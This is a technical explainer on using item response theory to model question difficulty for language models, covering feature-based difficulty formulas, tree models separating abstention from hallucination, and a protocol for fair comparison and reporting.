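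### Difficulty from features plus a remainder

An ordinary IRT model gives each item a difficulty without explaining it. Explanatory IRT predicts the difficulty from features of the item and adds a remainder for whatever the features miss. Suppose that a fit to many models' answers gives this formula, where $c_j$ is the number of training passages that mention both the subject and the answer of item $j$:

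$$b_j = 2 - 0.5\log_{10}(c_j + 1) + \varepsilon_j$$

If the remainder $\varepsilon_j$ is zero, a fact counted 9 times has a difficulty of 1.5 and a fact counted 9,999 times has a difficulty of 0. Under the Rasch model, a language model with ability 1 answers the first correctly 38% of the time and the second 73% of the time. Each tenfold increase in $c_j + 1$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.65.

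An analyst could add other measures to the same formula, each with its own weight, such as the average expert rating, the count for the strongest wrong answer, and a marker for questions that reverse the usual order of a fact.

Without the remainder, this would be a linear logistic test model, which assumes that the features determine difficulty completely. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* fitted versions with and without a remainder to computer-generated number puzzles. That assumption is more defensible for these puzzles, because the generator's rules largely determine what each one requires, but it would be a bad assumption for trivia.

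The smaller the remainders, the more of the difficulty the features explain. If the log counts have a standard deviation of 1, the frequency part of the formula has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the remainders also have a standard deviation of 1, frequency explains 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance in difficulty. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) used explanatory IRT on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks. The software project that a task came from explained only 7% of the variance in difficulty, leaving nearly all of it in the remainders.

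### What a large remainder means

Suppose a fact counted 9,999 times has a fitted difficulty of 3 instead of the predicted 0. Models with ability 1 then get it right only 12% of the time, although it seems to be common knowledge. The wrong answers can help explain why. If nearly all of them are the same, the training text may repeat a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong and the models right. If they are all different, the count is more likely to be wrong, perhaps inflated by mentions of a famous namesake.

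*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) offers a more formal way to use wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. It adapts the nominal response model, an IRT model that treats each option as a separate outcome, to language models. In one school science question, the right answer is the Sun, but models with partial knowledge tend to choose Saturn.

Faulty answer keys can make questions appear much harder. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* found that GSM8K questions with a flawed reference answer were 3.7 units harder than the rest. These were 1% of the test questions, probably only two, since the published percentages fit a test set of 200. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but an effect that large would be easy to see in a list of remainders.

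Small remainders deserve less attention. For example, if few models have answered an item and its estimated difficulty has a standard error of 0.7, a remainder of 1 could easily be due to chance.

### Items that no model has answered

The formula can use a new item's count to give it a starting difficulty before any model has answered it. This estimate is very rough. If remainders have a standard deviation of 1, a fact counted 9 times has a 95% chance of having a difficulty between about −0.5 and 3.5. A model with ability 1 could then have anywhere from an 8% to an 82% chance of answering correctly.

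Answers narrow the range quickly. Starting from 1.5, these are the most probable difficulties after models with ability 1 have tried the item:

| Answers | Revised difficulty |
|---|---|
| One model, right | 1.0 |
| One model, wrong | 1.8 |
| 20 models, 14 right | 0.4 |
| 20 models, none right | 3.3 |

In the third row, the answers alone would give 0.15, so the count still has a small influence. In the last row, the answers alone would give an infinite difficulty. A fact counted 999 times that all 20 models also missed would get 3.0, so the count separates two items that an ordinary Rasch fit would treat as equally hard. That ordering is only as reliable as the formula, because the answers give no evidence about which item is harder.

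Human testing has used item information like this for decades. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites work from 1988 that used it to stabilize difficulty estimates when few people had answered the items.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a program to predict difficulty from a question's text as part of the IRT fit. They used 172 language models and 22 datasets, and report that the predictions worked about as well as difficulties estimated from answers to each question.

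Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, got more modest results on coding tasks. They predicted difficulty from features such as the problem statement, the correct solution and the tests that a solution must pass. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether an agent succeeds:

| Prediction based on | New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Pro as a wholly new test |
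|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.571 |
| Best set of task features | 0.845 | 0.763 | 0.696 |
| IRT fitted to all the answers | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

The last row is too high to be a realistic target because its fit used the same answers it predicts. Even so, features seem to work much better for new tasks in a familiar test than for a new test. Ge and colleagues call the predictions for a new test a coarse first estimate.

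*AutoIRT* (2024) found in simulations that predictions for unseen items improved dramatically as the predictor was trained on more items. A formula for rare facts would therefore need many rare facts in its training set. Fitting it to common facts and extrapolating to rare ones would be risky.

### Correct, wrong or abstained

A tree-shaped IRT model, or IRTree, can keep abstentions separate from wrong answers. The first branch is whether the model answers at all, and the second is whether its answer is right. As *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (2020) explains, most such models give each respondent a separate parameter for each branch, where older models typically use a single ability throughout. For language models, the branches could be

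$$P(\text{answers}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_i - d_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{answers}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $w_i$ is the model's willingness to answer and $d_j$ is how strongly the item discourages answering. Take two models with ability 1, an item with difficulty 1.5 and $d_j = 0$:

| | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness 2.2 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
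| Willingness −1.4 | 7% | 12% | 80% |

The models know equally much and face the same item, but one hallucinates more than four times as often.

In a parallel case with humans, *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* applied an IRTree in 2019 to examiners who could call a piece of evidence inconclusive or of no value. The model allowed for some examiners using those verdicts more readily than others.

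Language models vary widely in their willingness to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% to 63.0% across models. Replacing the right answer with another wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, so abstention depended far more on the model than on whether the question could be answered.

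The tree's second branch can make hard items look easy, because a model tends to answer the particular questions it knows. If only five models attempt an obscure question and all five know the answer, the question will look easy. Asking every question twice, once with abstention allowed and once without, would show how the other models would have answered. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) has suitable wording for the second run: "Never abstain. Make your best guess if unsure." For the first run, one of its prompts awards 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

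An analyst could also include the model's confidence, which Kumaran and colleagues kept separate from item difficulty when predicting abstention. Each pair of model and item has its own confidence value. Explanatory IRT can include such values because its general form has separate terms for features of respondents, items and respondent-item pairs. *Explaining Person-by-Item Responses using Person- and Item-Level Predictors via Random Forests* sets out this form.

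False acceptance needs to be modeled as a separate outcome because it is measured with a different prompt. Each falsehood would get a parameter for how easily models accept it, and each model would get one for how well it rejects falsehoods. The predictors could include the count for the true fact, the source of the claim, and whether the same model answered the plain question correctly. Invented things need a separate marker because, with a count of zero, the formula above would give them a difficulty of 2, as if they were real facts that nobody had written about.

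### Two existing combinations

*KGHaluBench* combines seven figures into a popularity score for each entity: page views, site links, linked entities, identifiers in other databases, length of the Wikipedia article, number of Wikidata statements and number of references. An automated search chose the weights using 51,000 model responses. The difficulty of a question is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(Q - P)}}$$

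where $P$ is popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, $Q$ is the average complexity of the three facts requested, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply difficulty rises. This looks like the Rasch formula, but it has no remainder, so a question with a faulty answer or a famous myth gets the same score as any other question with the same features.

The score also depends partly on the model's response. If a model describes the wrong entity, the calculation replaces the complexity of the three requested facts with an average for that type of entity. The same question can therefore have different difficulty scores for different models, depending on whether they describe the right entity.

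Every run has new questions, so *KGHaluBench* uses these difficulty scores to adjust for some runs being harder than others. It multiplies a model's accuracy by the difficulty of the run's questions relative to the average. This reduced the typical spread between runs only from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points. A large reduction was unlikely, because if difficulty has a correlation of 0.4 with the model's scores, it explains about 16% of their variance, and even a perfect adjustment would leave a spread of roughly 2.36 points.

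Bulut's model for coding agents includes a remainder for each task. It also treats an agent's ability as the sum of one part for its language model, one for its scaffold (the program that supplies the agent's tools and prompts) and one for that particular pair. Across 166 runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variance in ability, but 93 of the 111 language models appeared with only one scaffold, which made their effects hard to separate. In the 35 runs where language models and scaffolds overlapped properly, scaffolds accounted for 14%.

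If each model takes a factual test with its own prompt or thinking setting, the scores can reflect those settings as well as knowledge. Running several models under each of several settings would show how much of a score comes from knowledge.

The approach also suits tests with very hard items. In the main fit, Bulut kept the 27 tasks that no run had solved, but left them out of a two-parameter model fitted for comparison.

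### A fair comparison in five steps

1. **Give every measure the same items.** Each item needs a co-occurrence count, page views, answers from a pool of models, and ratings from several specialists working independently. The evaluator should choose items from every frequency band without first removing those that models answer correctly, since that kind of selection can hide the effect of rarity. At least some of the tested models should have searchable training text.

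2. **Hold out whole model families.** Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, do this when they predict a new model's score from earlier models' responses. Relatives can make a method look much better than it is. Bulut's predictions of an agent's success rate missed by 4.6 percentage points when the same model and scaffold also appeared together in the fit, and by 11.7 when neither appeared.

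3. **Hold out items too.** The evaluator should learn the weights from some items and test them on others, keeping all questions about one entity together. There are two cases to test. In one, the pool has answered the new items, so fitted difficulty is available. In the other, nobody has, and only counts, ratings and other features can help.

4. **Measure what each one adds to the rest.** Overlapping measures can each look useless. On SWE-bench Verified, the full set of features that Ge and colleagues obtained from a language model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.845, against 0.786 for the problem statement alone. Yet removing any one of the other three sources cost at most 0.012. Each measure therefore needs two results, one alone and one as the last addition. Gains can also be too small to trust. Xiong and colleagues predicted how hard medical questions are for people, and adding language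 models' own answers to their pairwise difficulty judgments brought only gains within sampling error.

5. **Repeat the analysis on rare facts alone.** This needs more items than it may seem. With 200 failures and 200 successes from one model, an AUROC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a measure that scores 0.63 might be no better.

The evaluator should calculate AUROC separately for each tested model. When strong and weak models are pooled, a method can score well just by separating strong models from weak ones, which is how average success rates alone reached 0.718 in the coding results. The evaluator should also separately analyze wrong answers when a model is forced to respond, hallucinations, abstentions and false acceptances, because a measure could predict one well and another badly.

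### What an evaluation report should disclose

NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of reporting test results can rely on unstated assumptions and fail to quantify uncertainty. Its guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends explicit statistical models, which can also estimate item difficulty. For a difficulty measure, a reader would need to know:

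- **Whose difficulty it is.** The report should list the models in the pool with their versions and dates, and state whether the tested model or any relative was among them. For expert ratings, it should give the number of raters per item, their fields and how closely they agreed.
- **How the counts were made.** This covers the corpus, the matching method, the maximum distance between names, and the treatment of zeros and failed searches.
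- **The exact prompt.** It should include the language, the thinking setting and any statement about how abstentions score.
- **Which items were dropped.** The list should include items that every model failed and items with suspicious answer keys.
- **The formula and its errors.** Readers need the weights, the share of variance explained, the size of the remainders, and the results on held-out items and families.
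- **The answers to each item.** These should record correct, wrong and abstained separately, so that others can refit the model or use a different denominator. Published totals let readers check the files. Bulut found that two of the 41 runs with a reported score had broken result files, one of which marked every task as failed. Including those two runs would have raised the estimated variance for model-scaffold pairs more than fivefold.
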